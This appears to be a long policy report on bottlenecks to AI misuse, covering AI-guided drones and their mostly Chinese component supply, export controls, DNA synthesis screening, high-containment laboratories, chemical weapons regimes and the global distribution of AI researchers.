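| Most missions with small, cheap FPV drones, according to front-line operators | 10–15% | 5 to 7.5 times |
| Bondar's main comparison | 10–20% | 3.75 to 7.5 times |
| Typical FPV mission, according to Tollast | 30% | 2.5 times |
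| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 1.5 to 2.5 times |

Bondar summarises the effect as a three- to fourfold improvement, which is at or below the bottom of the range that the study's percentages imply. The study also reports that the number of drones needed per target falls from eight or nine to one or two. This may not be separate evidence, because if each drone has the same chance of success, the average number needed is one divided by that chance, or about seven drones at 15% and 1.3 at 75%.

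"Success" is also a loose term, since Ukrainian forces expect the drone only to land within a reasonable distance of the chosen point, which may disable a tank without destroying it. Accounts conflict on whether the drones can hit moving targets. Manufacturers told Bondar that one widely used system could hit vehicles travelling at up to 80 kilometres an hour, while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that Ukraine's AI drones can't yet hit moving trucks.

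AI guidance probably helps a good deal against jamming, and probably helps inexperienced pilots most. Bondar reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. How much AI guidance helps on average is still unclear, and few of the drones had it. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. In November 2025 Tollast estimated that still only a small percentage of tactical drones could lock on to a target. Most of the damage drones have done in this war therefore came from cheap remote-controlled aircraft and provides little evidence about AI.

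### Motors, magnets, batteries and cameras

An AI-guided drone needs the same airframe, motors and batteries as an ordinary one. A dozen Ukrainian manufacturers interviewed for *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (Kullab, 2026) said that magnets, motors, chips, thermal sensors and battery cells still largely come from China.

The magnets are probably the hardest part to replace. Drone motors use magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal that makes them very strong for their weight, and China produces about 90% of it. One expert told Tollast that a buyer could insist on magnets from elsewhere, at ten times the cost. Makers of electric cars and wind turbines want the same magnets, so new mines and factories outside China won't necessarily supply drone makers first.

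A hobbyist can put a motor together. Allan Evans, who runs the American drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that the hard part is making 10,000 identical ones, testing them and keeping the price down. Chinese factories have had about 30 years of practice. Similarly, Ukraine can assemble battery packs but has to import the cells.

Ordinary cameras come from more places, and Japan's Sony is one supplier. Thermal cameras, which detect heat and so work at night, are harder to get. Their lenses often contain germanium, which is plentiful in China, and few factories outside China make the sensors for export. An executive at the Ukrainian camera maker Odd Systems told Kullab that Europe produces about 600,000 thermal sensors a year, while Ukraine needs an estimated 4 million. Europe's entire output would meet only 15% of that need.

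### Where the small processors come from

Every drone has a flight controller, a circuit board whose processor reads the motion sensors and adjusts the motors. A drone with AI guidance may have a second, more powerful processor for the video. Neither processor needs to be nearly as advanced as an AI chip for a data centre. Flight controllers commonly use chips made with 40-nanometre manufacturing technology, which was new in about 2008.

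Companies in several countries design the processors. STMicroelectronics, a European company, makes a family of processors that one professional described to Tollast as the industry standard. The company has expanded production in China to keep its costs competitive, and a Chinese company now sells a comparable chip. The British company Raspberry Pi designs a small processor that TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. The reconnaissance drones that the German company Quantum Systems supplies to Ukraine carry more powerful small computers from Nvidia.

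It can be hard to tell where a chip came from. Many chips have no mark of origin, and 44% of the companies in a 2024 American survey could not determine whether their products contained chips from Chinese factories.

The supply of drone parts has no chokepoint like ASML's lithography machines. China can already make these processors without foreign help, and the same parts go into many civilian products, so a ban on selling them for drones would be difficult to enforce. The main drawback of avoiding Chinese parts is the higher price. In 2025 a flight controller that met American rules against Chinese electronics cost over $90, and the part that drives the motors cost another $90, while a Ukrainian shop sold a comparable Chinese set for $70.

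### What Ukraine makes and what it imports

Ukraine built an industry on these parts in about three years. The figures below, from Bondar, Tollast and a RUSI commentary, don't all measure the same things.

| Year | Ukrainian drone production |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000 to 5,000 |
| 2023 | About 600,000, FPV drones only |
| 2024 | About 2 million (CSIS) or over 2.2 million (RUSI) |
| 2025 | 4.5 million, as a projection |

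Tollast treats the 4.5 million figure as an indicator because many companies, charities and government bodies buy drones separately. In March 2026, DroneXL (2026) put Ukraine's use at about 9,000 drones a day, or 3.3 million a year, so production in the millions is at least plausible.

Ukrainian companies built 96% of the drones that the country's armed forces used in 2024, according to Bondar, but that figure refers to finished aircraft. FDD's *China is a Key Factor in Ukraine’s Surging Drone Industry* (2025) reports that the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian think tank, found in October 2025 that manufacturers still relied overwhelmingly on Chinese parts.

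According to customs data, China directly supplied almost 90% of the drone parts that Ukraine imported in early 2024, but only 28% of those it imported between January and August 2026. Kullab warns that many parts recorded as coming from Poland or the Czech Republic were very likely Chinese. The data also leave out parts made in Ukraine, some of which contain Chinese materials, such as the magnets in motors.

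Ukraine has replaced some Chinese drone components with domestic ones. The founder of Vyriy, a drone maker, told Kullab that the company had relied on China for nearly 90% of its components three years earlier and that Ukrainian companies now made 70% to 80% of them. Nobody seems to know the share for the industry as a whole. Yuriy Lomikovsky, co-founder of an association of Ukrainian defence companies, told Militarnyi that a substantial share of components was Chinese and that there were no figures on what the Ukrainian market could supply.

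Drones are more expensive to build without Chinese parts. A Ukrainian motor costs about $150 and a Chinese one about $70, according to DroneXL. An executive at TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, told Kullab that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60% and cut production by a similar proportion. CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* reported in August 2026 that the European Union had granted Ukraine an exemption to buy Chinese drone parts. Hood, in *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China*, describes it as a waiver of EU procurement rules.

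### DJI's drones at war

The Chinese company DJI says it opposes the use of its drones in combat, and it gave up revenue to back that position in April 2022, when it suspended sales in both Russia and Ukraine two months after Russia's full-scale invasion.

The Russian and Ukrainian armies have both used DJI's drones throughout the war. Ukrainian forces had thousands of its Mavic quadcopters during the defence of Kyiv, according to a Ukrainian charity that Tollast cites. Soldiers used them to watch Russian columns, direct artillery and drop grenades. The Ukrainian government announced purchases of 2,372 DJI drones in March 2022 and 4,200 in May 2024. In October 2023 Ukraine's prime minister claimed that his country was buying 60% of DJI's production, which is hard to believe because DJI has customers all over the world. Some Russian units had so many DJI drones that they could sacrifice the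 cheaper ones to find out where the Ukrainians were jamming.

Volunteers and resellers in other countries supplied many of these drones. In April 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned one reseller, in the United Arab Emirates, for supplying Russian importers. DJI can refuse to deal with an army, but it has little control over a camera drone once a shop in a third country has sold it. It keeps some influence through software updates and built-in limits, such as a maximum altitude, but both armies altered the software to remove limits that got in their way.

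DJI's opposition to military use may still be sincere. A company that wanted to prevent such use would face the same problem, because the same features make a drone good for filming weddings and watching trenches.

### Production in Russia, Iran, Turkey and elsewhere

Russia's best-known drone factory, at Alabuga in Tatarstan, assembles the Shahed, an Iranian drone that flies long distances and explodes on impact. Iran developed the Shahed under sanctions, and investigators have found many ordinary Western electronic parts in its wreckage. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, says Chinese parts are now replacing the Western ones in Russia's version (RBC-Ukraine, *Russian Shahed drones increasingly rely on Chinese parts*, 2026).

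Russia's smaller drones also depend on Chinese parts. Tollast notes that companies have advertised Russian-assembled models with Chinese brand names still visible on the motors. The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that China supplies nearly 90% of the critical technology Russia gets that is restricted by Western sanctions, up from 80% a year earlier. That figure comes from people familiar with unpublished data and covers much more than drones.

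Turkey's leading drone manufacturer, Baykar, builds large armed drones for military customers and has sold them to more than 30 countries. Because these drones are built as weapons, nobody has to repurpose them, and the Turkish government can decide who gets them.

Other countries are trying to build small drones without Chinese parts, but so far on a much smaller scale. In mid-2025, three leading American manufacturers could together make about 48,000 a year, and Tollast expected Taiwan to make 10,000 tactical drones that year. Ukraine would use up that combined total in less than a week at 9,000 a day. China has reportedly ordered a million drones for its own forces.

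### Armed groups and criminals

Non-state groups were using commercial drones as weapons years before the full-scale war in Ukraine. ISIS dropped small munitions from them over Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Hamas used them against Israeli observation towers in October 2023. Mexican cartels have attacked rivals and police with them, and resistance groups in Myanmar have built whole drone units from commercial parts.

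In these cases a person steered the drone by remote control. The long-range drones used by Yemen's Houthis can instead fly to coordinates entered before launch. These drones come largely from Iran or use Iranian designs. Flying to a fixed point takes an autopilot, which doesn't need AI.

There is much less public evidence about AI guidance. The most frequently cited case is from Libya, where forces fighting for the internationally recognised government used Turkish-made attack drones. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that the drones could operate without a data link, but it did not establish that any of them had selected a target by itself.

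The lack of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring. Video of an attack rarely shows whether a pilot or a computer steered during the last few seconds, so investigators could miss AI guidance. Many camera drones can also follow a person or a car as sold. According to Tollast, one Chinese manufacturer advertises AI target recognition on a commercial model. A group with such a drone already has a basic form of AI tracking, though nobody has trained it on military targets or tested it against jamming.

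Ukraine's experience shows that the parts for AI-guided drones are cheap. But Ukraine also had engineers, constant testing at the front and a ministry with a huge collection of footage. Most armed groups have none of these, and they may not want AI guidance much, because an ordinary remote-controlled drone works well enough against a police station or a village without jammers.

### China's export rules and their effect

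Because so much of the supply is Chinese, China's government has more power over it than any other government does. China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international group for coordinating export controls on dual-use goods, and sets its own export rules. It began requiring export licences for some high-performance drones and parts in September 2023, then widened the list a year later. It also bans exporters from supplying civilian drones they know are for military use.

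China tightened its drone export controls in 2026. On 5 August it began reviewing exports of listed drones, key parts and technology to the United States case by case, citing national security and non-proliferation, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). In October it announced wider controls for all destinations. These took effect on 18 November and require licences for complete drones, critical components, software and technology above certain technical thresholds, according to DIGITIMES's *China tightens drone export controls, extending restrictions to critical components, technologies* (2026). The listed parts include some engines, radio modules, speed controllers and electric motors.

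The earlier rules did not stop the supply of parts, but they made them more expensive and harder to get. Ukraine's output of FPV drones rose from around 600,000 in 2023 to more than 1.5 million in 2024, while the rules were in force and most of the imported parts were Chinese. Tollast cites reports that some components had tripled in price by early 2024, and Kullab found that the rules had caused delays and pushed Ukrainian companies towards intermediaries in other countries.

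They also seem to have affected the two sides unequally. In the first half of 2024 China shipped $14.5 million of drones directly to Russia, 72 times the value of its direct shipments to Ukraine, which works out to about $200,000. The gap in actual supply was surely smaller, since these figures exclude drones that reached Ukraine through other countries. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, told an interviewer that China was "slightly on Russia's side", and that "slightly" means a lot for a country as large as China.

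The November rules could hurt Russia more, because they cover some of the engines in the Shaheds that it assembles at Alabuga. Vlasiuk thanked China for the rules and said that Ukraine had given it detailed information about the components and their manufacturers. According to The Moscow Times, he added that the rules still did not cover some critical parts. Less than three weeks later, it is too early to see an effect, and much depends on which licences China's commerce ministry grants.

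Western sanctions on Russia suggest how controls might partly succeed. A Ukrainian official told RBC-Ukraine that Russia can't always get the components it wants, and that when it can, the quantity and price don't meet its needs. These shortages matter to an army that uses thousands of drones a day. But a gang that wants a dozen can buy camera drones that fall below China's technical thresholds for export controls, and its purchase looks like any other customer's.

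## Where are the laboratories and materials for biological and chemical work?

Ordinary laboratories, DNA suppliers and chemical plants exist in most of the world. Laboratories built for the most dangerous pathogens are much rarer, and a count published in early 2023 found 51 in operation. Nearly all of these places serve medicine, research or industry, so governments try to check particular customers, genetic sequences and chemicals rather than close the places off.

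### From a design to a substance

An AI model can propose a molecule or explain an experiment, but to cause harm with that output, someone still has to obtain materials and equipment, find a place to work and do the work correctly. A drone builder can buy most parts from a hobby shop without explaining why, but suppliers of biological and chemical materials are more likely to ask who the customer is and what the order is for.

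Boulanin and colleagues cite an experiment that illustrates how far a model gets on its own. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues describe how they used a model built for finding medicines to propose toxic molecules instead, though they made none of them. The result shows that the same software can serve opposite purposes, but not how many of the proposed molecules would have worked as predicted or whether anyone could have made them.

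Findings like this contribute to a disagreement that Boulanin and colleagues record. AI researchers worry about easier access to knowledge, while biosecurity experts point to the other barriers and argue that even a model that can generate a list of steps doesn't change the threat by itself.

Both could be right about different people. Someone who already works in a well-equipped laboratory may lack only knowledge, some of which a good model could supply. Someone with no laboratory gains much less. A 2026 trial also found that AI help made no significant difference to novices attempting a core set of laboratory tasks.

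The two professions also overlap more than this suggests. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026), from a centre for health security at Johns Hopkins University, think AI now touches nearly every stage of weapons development, including the search for materials. But they still regard making DNA as the key chokepoint, because that step turns a digital sequence into a physical thing. On that view, checking DNA orders becomes more important as models improve.

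### Laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens

Laboratories that handle pathogens are graded on four biosafety levels. At the highest, BSL-4, staff wear sealed suits and work behind elaborate security systems. The Japan Times (2023) reported that 69 BSL-4 laboratories were operating, under construction or planned, compared with about 25 a decade earlier. The figures come from Global BioLabs, a mapping project run by King's College London and George Mason University.

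In 2021 the project counted 59 laboratories in 23 countries, including sites not yet open. A summary by ACSH, an American science-advocacy group, gives the breakdown by continent.

| Region | BSL-4 laboratories, 2021 |
|---|---|
| Europe | 25 |
| North America | 14 |
| Asia | 13 |
| Australia | 4 |
| Africa | 3 |

By 2023 the total of 69 labs covered 27 countries, according to Medical Xpress' *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens not matched by biosafety and biosecurity* (2023). Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* gives the number in operation as 51, which leaves 18 planned or under construction. Some of those have probably opened since.

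Asia's share of laboratories is growing. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* found that most new construction was there, and that India had announced plans for four more laboratories. About three-quarters of the operating laboratories were in cities, which matters more for accidents than for misuse.

An armed group is very unlikely to have a laboratory like these. They are expensive and hard to hide, and in the 2021 count, governments ran 60% of them for public health. Misuse by a government or a trusted member of staff is more plausible. Only three of the 23 countries in that count had national oversight of research that could serve both civilian and military ends.

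BSL-3 laboratories, one level below BSL-4, are far more common, so a map of the world's BSL-4 laboratories shows only a small part of the world's capacity for serious biological work. Nobody has a complete list of BSL-3 laboratories. In the United States, two federal programmes cover much but not all of the research at this level, according to *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The World Health Organization publishes guidance on safe practice, but no international body monitors or regulates high-containment research.

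### Who makes DNA, and who buys it

DNA stores genetic information as a sequence of four kinds of chemical unit, usually written as letters. Researchers can send a sequence to a supplier, which builds the molecule and ships it. Biologists routinely order DNA this way to develop vaccines or study how a gene works. The trade is worth about $6 billion in 2026, and *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast that it will be worth four times as much by 2034.

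There are better figures on where DNA is bought than on where it is made. Mehta and Hopkins report that the United States accounts for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases and North America for 40% to 55%, depending on which products are counted. Most buyers are drug companies, universities, and contract research or manufacturing firms. China is the largest market without national guidance on screening. Zakaria and colleagues report more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, so the industry is much less concentrated than AI chip production.

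Screening is the industry's main safeguard against misuse. The supplier's software compares each order with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks that the customer is a real person or organisation with a plausible reason for ordering. If the software flags an order, staff can ask for more evidence or refuse the sale. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of large suppliers, agreed on common screening procedures long before any government required them.

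Only 69 of the roughly 700 suppliers, just under 10%, have screening that outsiders can identify from public information. That figure almost certainly understates how much DNA the industry screens, because a company may screen without advertising it and the biggest companies handle far more orders than the smallest. A June 2026 open letter, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, says that many of the largest providers already screen and record orders voluntarily. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of the share of orders that are screened.

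A more precise public count might not be desirable anyway. By 2030, the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants public disclosures to stay vague enough that a criminal couldn't work out which companies might let an order through. Researchers therefore have to measure progress partly in private.

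### Benchtop machines

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Researchers do not have to wait for a delivery, but no outside supplier looks at each sequence. A check at the time of sale covers only the first buyer's identity and stated purpose, and the machine may run for years.

Regulators have therefore begun to ask for screening built into benchtop synthesisers. The new American policy requires the machines to block any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use under tested conditions. The European Union's proposed law would also require built-in screening. There is no official worldwide count of benchtop synthesisers, so it is hard to know how many older ones the new requirements would miss.

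### Screening rules in late 2026

None of the four jurisdictions below yet requires screening of every DNA order. The International Organization for Standardization published a technical standard in 2024 that describes how to screen, but countries do not have to adopt it.

| Jurisdiction | Current position | What is compulsory | What is voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy issued on 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers | Screening for privately funded customers |
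| European Union | Biotech Act proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | No EU-wide screening duty yet | Screening, until the law applies |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance of 8 October 2024 | No general screening duty | Checks on both sequences and customers |
| China | No national screening guidance | No national screening duty | Large suppliers follow the industry consortium's rules |

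The United States has gone furthest, though slowly. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI and tied screening to federal research money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026) says the 2024 framework's first stage was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, a deadline they missed by 15 months.

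The replacement policy is stricter. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that certified suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory. They must also check who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and run realistic tests of suppliers, whereas the old system relied mainly on suppliers' own statements. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can also count against their university.

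The policy doesn't cover private companies or individuals who take no federal money. About 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework*. The share may differ for DNA orders, since drug companies are among the biggest customers. NTI points out that a later administration could rewrite the policy and that NIST's work depends on funding.

A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026 would require every provider selling to American customers to screen, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories of the June letter in favour of compulsory screening, alongside Nobel laureates and leaders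 of companies that make DNA. DNA companies that already screen have a commercial reason to support a requirement, because they compete with others that save the expense. Mehta and Hopkins warn that badly designed rules could protect large companies from smaller rivals. Congress had not passed the bill by November, and NTI now hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

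The European Commission's proposal is broader than the American policy because it would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, whoever pays for the research. Member states would audit suppliers, and a company that broke the rules could face penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide annual revenue. The screening rules are still a proposal. Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported progress in June on a separate directive, which deals with genetically modified micro-organisms and organ processing.

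Britain's guidance includes much of what the American and European rules require, but carries no penalties. Under the guidance, as *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026) describes it, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask customers to update their details every 18 months. Customers should say when an order contains a sequence of concern and explain why they need it. For some sequences, the supplier must see proof that the customer has legal permission to hold them.

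Several major suppliers in China, including BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the industry consortium and have declared that they screen. China lacks national screening guidance, which Mehta and Hopkins attribute partly to its weak ties with the informal network of officials who have spread screening policy among Western governments. Chinese suppliers are not necessarily careless as a result, but their procedures depend more on the companies themselves and on what foreign customers require.

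### When an order crosses a border

The American policy places the duty on the buyer, so it applies wherever the supplier is. A federally funded laboratory in Boston must use a certified supplier whether the DNA comes from California or China, so a foreign company must be certified to sell to it. Export law is the main national control on an American supplier's sales to foreign customers without federal funding.

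The European proposal would place the duty on sellers and manufacturers. It would cover a foreign company selling to a laboratory in Germany and a German company making DNA for customers elsewhere. The British guidance addresses customers as well as suppliers, so a British scientist should follow it even when ordering from abroad. However, nobody can compel a foreign supplier to cooperate. A Chinese supplier with customers in all these places may have to satisfy several sets of rules.

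Mehta and Hopkins think that American rules could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders, because suppliers in other countries won't want to lose American customers. That figure seems too high for the current policy. It assumes that a supplier must screen orders to sell to anyone in the United States. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill would require this, but the November policy covers only federally funded buyers. A supplier could also screen only its American orders, though one that has already paid for the software and trained staff might find it simpler to screen everything.

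Cooperation between governments is harder. Suppliers in different countries use different lists and rules for deciding when an order needs a closer look, so two suppliers may treat the same order differently. Mehta and Hopkins add that distrust between the United States and China discourages sharing information about suspicious customers.

### Cloud laboratories

A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers who may never visit it. The customer chooses a procedure and writes instructions in software. Robots and technicians carry out the instructions, and the customer receives the results online. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has a cloud laboratory for its researchers and students, and several companies sell similar services. Contract research firms have run experiments for customers for decades, but a cloud laboratory automates more of the work and lets the customer control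 it in greater detail.

There is no official count of cloud laboratories, and the distinction between them and ordinary automated laboratories is unclear. They are certainly rare compared with conventional laboratories, and the best-known are in the United States.

Cloud laboratories could become more important for misuse as AI agents learn to plan experiments and write the instructions themselves. A customer needs no equipment and less practical skill. But the operator knows who the customer is, sees every instruction and physically controls the materials, so it can refuse an experiment or stop one halfway. A company that rents out AI chips is in a similar position, but a laboratory operator can usually learn more about what the customer is doing. The protection depends on how well operators check customers and their instructions, and no international rule sets a minimum standard for these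 checks.

### The chemical industry

Chemical manufacturing is the largest and most widespread part of this infrastructure. China accounted for over 40% of world chemical sales in 2023, and the EU and the United States for a little over a tenth each, according to Cefic, the European chemical industry's association. Most other countries have smaller chemical industries, and many of the chemicals that could contribute to a weapon are also used in large quantities for ordinary purposes.

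The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states, deals with this by basing its ban on purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone makes or keeps it to cause harm, whether or not it appears on a list. A molecule newly proposed by a model would therefore fall under the ban as soon as someone made it for use as a weapon. The convention also lists chemicals that need closer supervision. Companies report their work with these to their governments, which pass the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The organisation's inspectors also visit industrial sites.

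The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons and has nearly as many members as the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it has no inspectorate. One practical reason is that pathogens can multiply, so the quantity a laboratory reports on the day of an inspection is less informative than a chemical plant's records.

### How the Australia Group works

The Australia Group is an informal arrangement through which governments coordinate export controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. Australia called its first meeting in 1985, after investigators found that Iraq had built its chemical weapons programme partly through ordinary trade with Western companies. At the time, countries controlled different chemicals, so a buyer refused in one country could try another.

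The group now has 43 participants, counting the European Union as one. They agree by consensus on common lists of certain chemicals, pathogens and toxins, as well as equipment for making or handling them. Each government writes the lists into its own law and decides whether to license a particular export. A government that refuses a licence informs the others, and they undertake not to approve essentially the same sale without first consulting it. This makes it harder for a buyer refused by one participant to get the same goods from another, but the arrangement isn't a treaty and has no court or inspectors to enforce it.

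The lists also cover synthetic genetic material. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) points out that a country can therefore have export laws that cover synthetic DNA and domestic laws that mention only natural pathogens. France has recently updated its domestic rules to cover both. Export licensing determines whether a listed item may leave the country, while screening is meant to establish what an order contains, even if it never crosses a border.

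Most countries are not in the group. Its members include the United States, most of Europe, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Argentina, Mexico and, since 2018, India. China, Russia and most countries in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia do not belong. Some non-members follow the group's lists anyway, as Singapore does in its export law, and China has its own controls on many of the same goods. Membership is therefore only a rough guide to how carefully a country controls its exports.

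Some governments outside such groups also object to them in principle. Boulanin and colleagues describe how China responded to American restrictions on AI chips partly with a UN resolution criticising multilateral export controls. This is awkward for the Australia Group, because China has the world's largest chemical industry but takes no part in writing the group's lists.

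## Where are the people with the skills, and can AI replace them?

Few people can build a frontier model, and most of them work in the United States or China, but many more people, in nearly every country, can adapt a finished one. Someone misusing AI also needs knowledge of the relevant field, such as electronics for a drone, network intrusion for a cyberattack, or laboratory work for a biological weapon. AI already does much of a hacker's work. It gave beginners only modest help with laboratory work in the largest public trial so far, which used models from mid-2025.

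### Three kinds of skill

Building a frontier model means choosing its design, preparing trillions of word-pieces of text and keeping thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Much of the know-how is tacit, learned by working on earlier models, and companies keep many of the details secret. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, and the developers of 80 of them did not release the training code.

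The teams are also large. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, counted 356 authors on the seven papers that describe DeepSeek's main models. By contrast, six researchers adapted Llama 2 for Chinese military use. Adapting a model mostly means choosing good examples and running free software on them. Someone who has taken a university course in machine learning could probably learn to do it in a few weeks.

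Nobody seems to have mapped field knowledge worldwide. There are electronics technicians wherever people repair phones, and trained laboratory workers wherever there are hospitals, universities or drug companies. Skilled network intruders are scarcer, and many learned their skills in an intelligence agency, a security company or a criminal group. A state can usually hire people with any of these skills. An armed group may well have an electronics hobbyist among its members but is unlikely to have a virologist.

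### Where the leading researchers studied and where they work

The best-known study of where elite AI researchers train and work is MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which updated a first edition from 2020. MacroPolo, an American think tank that closed in 2025, sampled researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences. It recorded where each earned a first degree, attended graduate school and worked. NeurIPS accepted 21.6% of submissions in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022, so MacroPolo describes these researchers as roughly the top 20% in AI. They are probably more select than that, since most AI researchers never submit a paper there.

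Damien Ma and Binyi Yang updated the tracker in September 2026 in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. The table combines their results with the earlier ones, some of which come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025).

| NeurIPS authors | First degree from China | Working in the United States | Working in China |
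|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 59% | 11% |
| 2022, earlier figures | 47% | 42% | 28% |
| 2022, figures from the 2026 update | 46% | 46% | 27% |
| 2025 | 57% | 34% | 41% |

The 2019 sample had only 675 authors, so chance alone could shift its percentages by up to about four points. The two versions of the American share in 2022 also differ by four points, so small changes between editions may not be real. But China's share of the workplaces rose by 13 or 14 points between 2022 and 2025, and the newest sample covers more than 10,000 people. China has very probably overtaken the United States on this measure.

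A separate analysis by *The Economist* found that half of the researchers at the 2025 conference had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

The United States still gains far more researchers from abroad than it loses. Ma and Yang put its net gain at 2,145 and China's net loss at 1,729. These figures compare how many people in the sample work in a country with how many took their first degree there, so they aren't annual flows. Of the 10,280 researchers, 34% work in the United States and 13% took their first degree there, a difference of about 2,160 people. For every American-trained researcher working in China, there are 30 Chinese-trained researchers working in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

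More Chinese graduates now stay at home. In 2025, 69% of the researchers with a first degree from China worked there, up from 57% in 2022. Nearly all of India's top researchers had left in 2019, and the country still kept only a fifth of them in 2022. South Korea keeps 77%. Two universities in Singapore are now among the world's top twenty institutions on Carnegie's list.

NeurIPS authors are an imperfect stand-in for people who can build frontier models, because companies that guard their methods won't let their engineers publish all their best work. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities produced one, according to Stanford HAI. Where these models were produced may therefore be a better guide to where the builders are. The United States produced 50, China 30, South Korea five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom one each.

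People often work outside their country of nationality, even at the leading companies. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a *Washington Post* article, mentions an analysis that found that 15% of the people who worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university.

### DeepSeek's home-trained staff

China can now train people for frontier work without sending them abroad. Johnston and Zegart traced the careers of 271 of DeepSeek's 356 authors and found that 145, or 53.5%, had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. They couldn't trace the other 85, so the share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41%, if all of those 85 had spent time abroad, to 65%, if none had.

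Eighty of the authors had at some point belonged to an American institution. They were the most cited group, and most of them are now in China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States has a problem keeping the researchers it trains.

Sheehan and Zhuang found nearly the opposite. They looked up 100 researchers with first degrees from China who were working in the United States in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there, 10 had moved to Chinese institutions and 3 were in other countries.

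The two results are compatible because the studies covered different groups of people. Anyone who writes papers for a Chinese company is likely to be in China, so a study of DeepSeek will find many who returned and miss those who stayed in California. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample avoids that problem, but it misses younger researchers who never left China. Their figure is the better measure of how many Chinese researchers leave the United States, while DeepSeek's staff list is better evidence that a leading laboratory no longer depends on returnees.

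But even a few returnees can matter a lot. One of the ten who went back was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

### Is the flow to the United States drying up?

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. If both figures are right, arrivals were already about 45% below their 2017 level a year earlier.

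That seems hard to reconcile with *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (Lang, Zhukov and colleagues, 2025), a study for the consulting firm BCG. It estimates that the United States gained a net 32,000 foreign AI workers in three years, about 7% of its AI workforce of 488,000.

The two studies measure different things. Stanford's 89% is the change in arrivals between two years, while BCG's 32,000 is total arrivals minus departures over several years. A country can receive far fewer people than it used to and still have more people arrive than leave each year. The studies also count different people. Stanford's data come from the company Zeki, which finds people outside China through their research papers, data sets and models. BCG counts workers who know techniques such as deep learning or computer vision, most of whom may never have published anything.

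Stanford also reports arrivals minus departures, and the American gain averaged about 325 people at its peak in 2022 and 26 in 2025. If these are monthly averages, as the chart's label suggests, the country was gaining about 3,900 authors and inventors a year at the peak and about 300 by 2025. BCG's total works out to nearly 11,000 workers a year over a period that ended in 2025, and much of that total therefore came before the worst of the decline.

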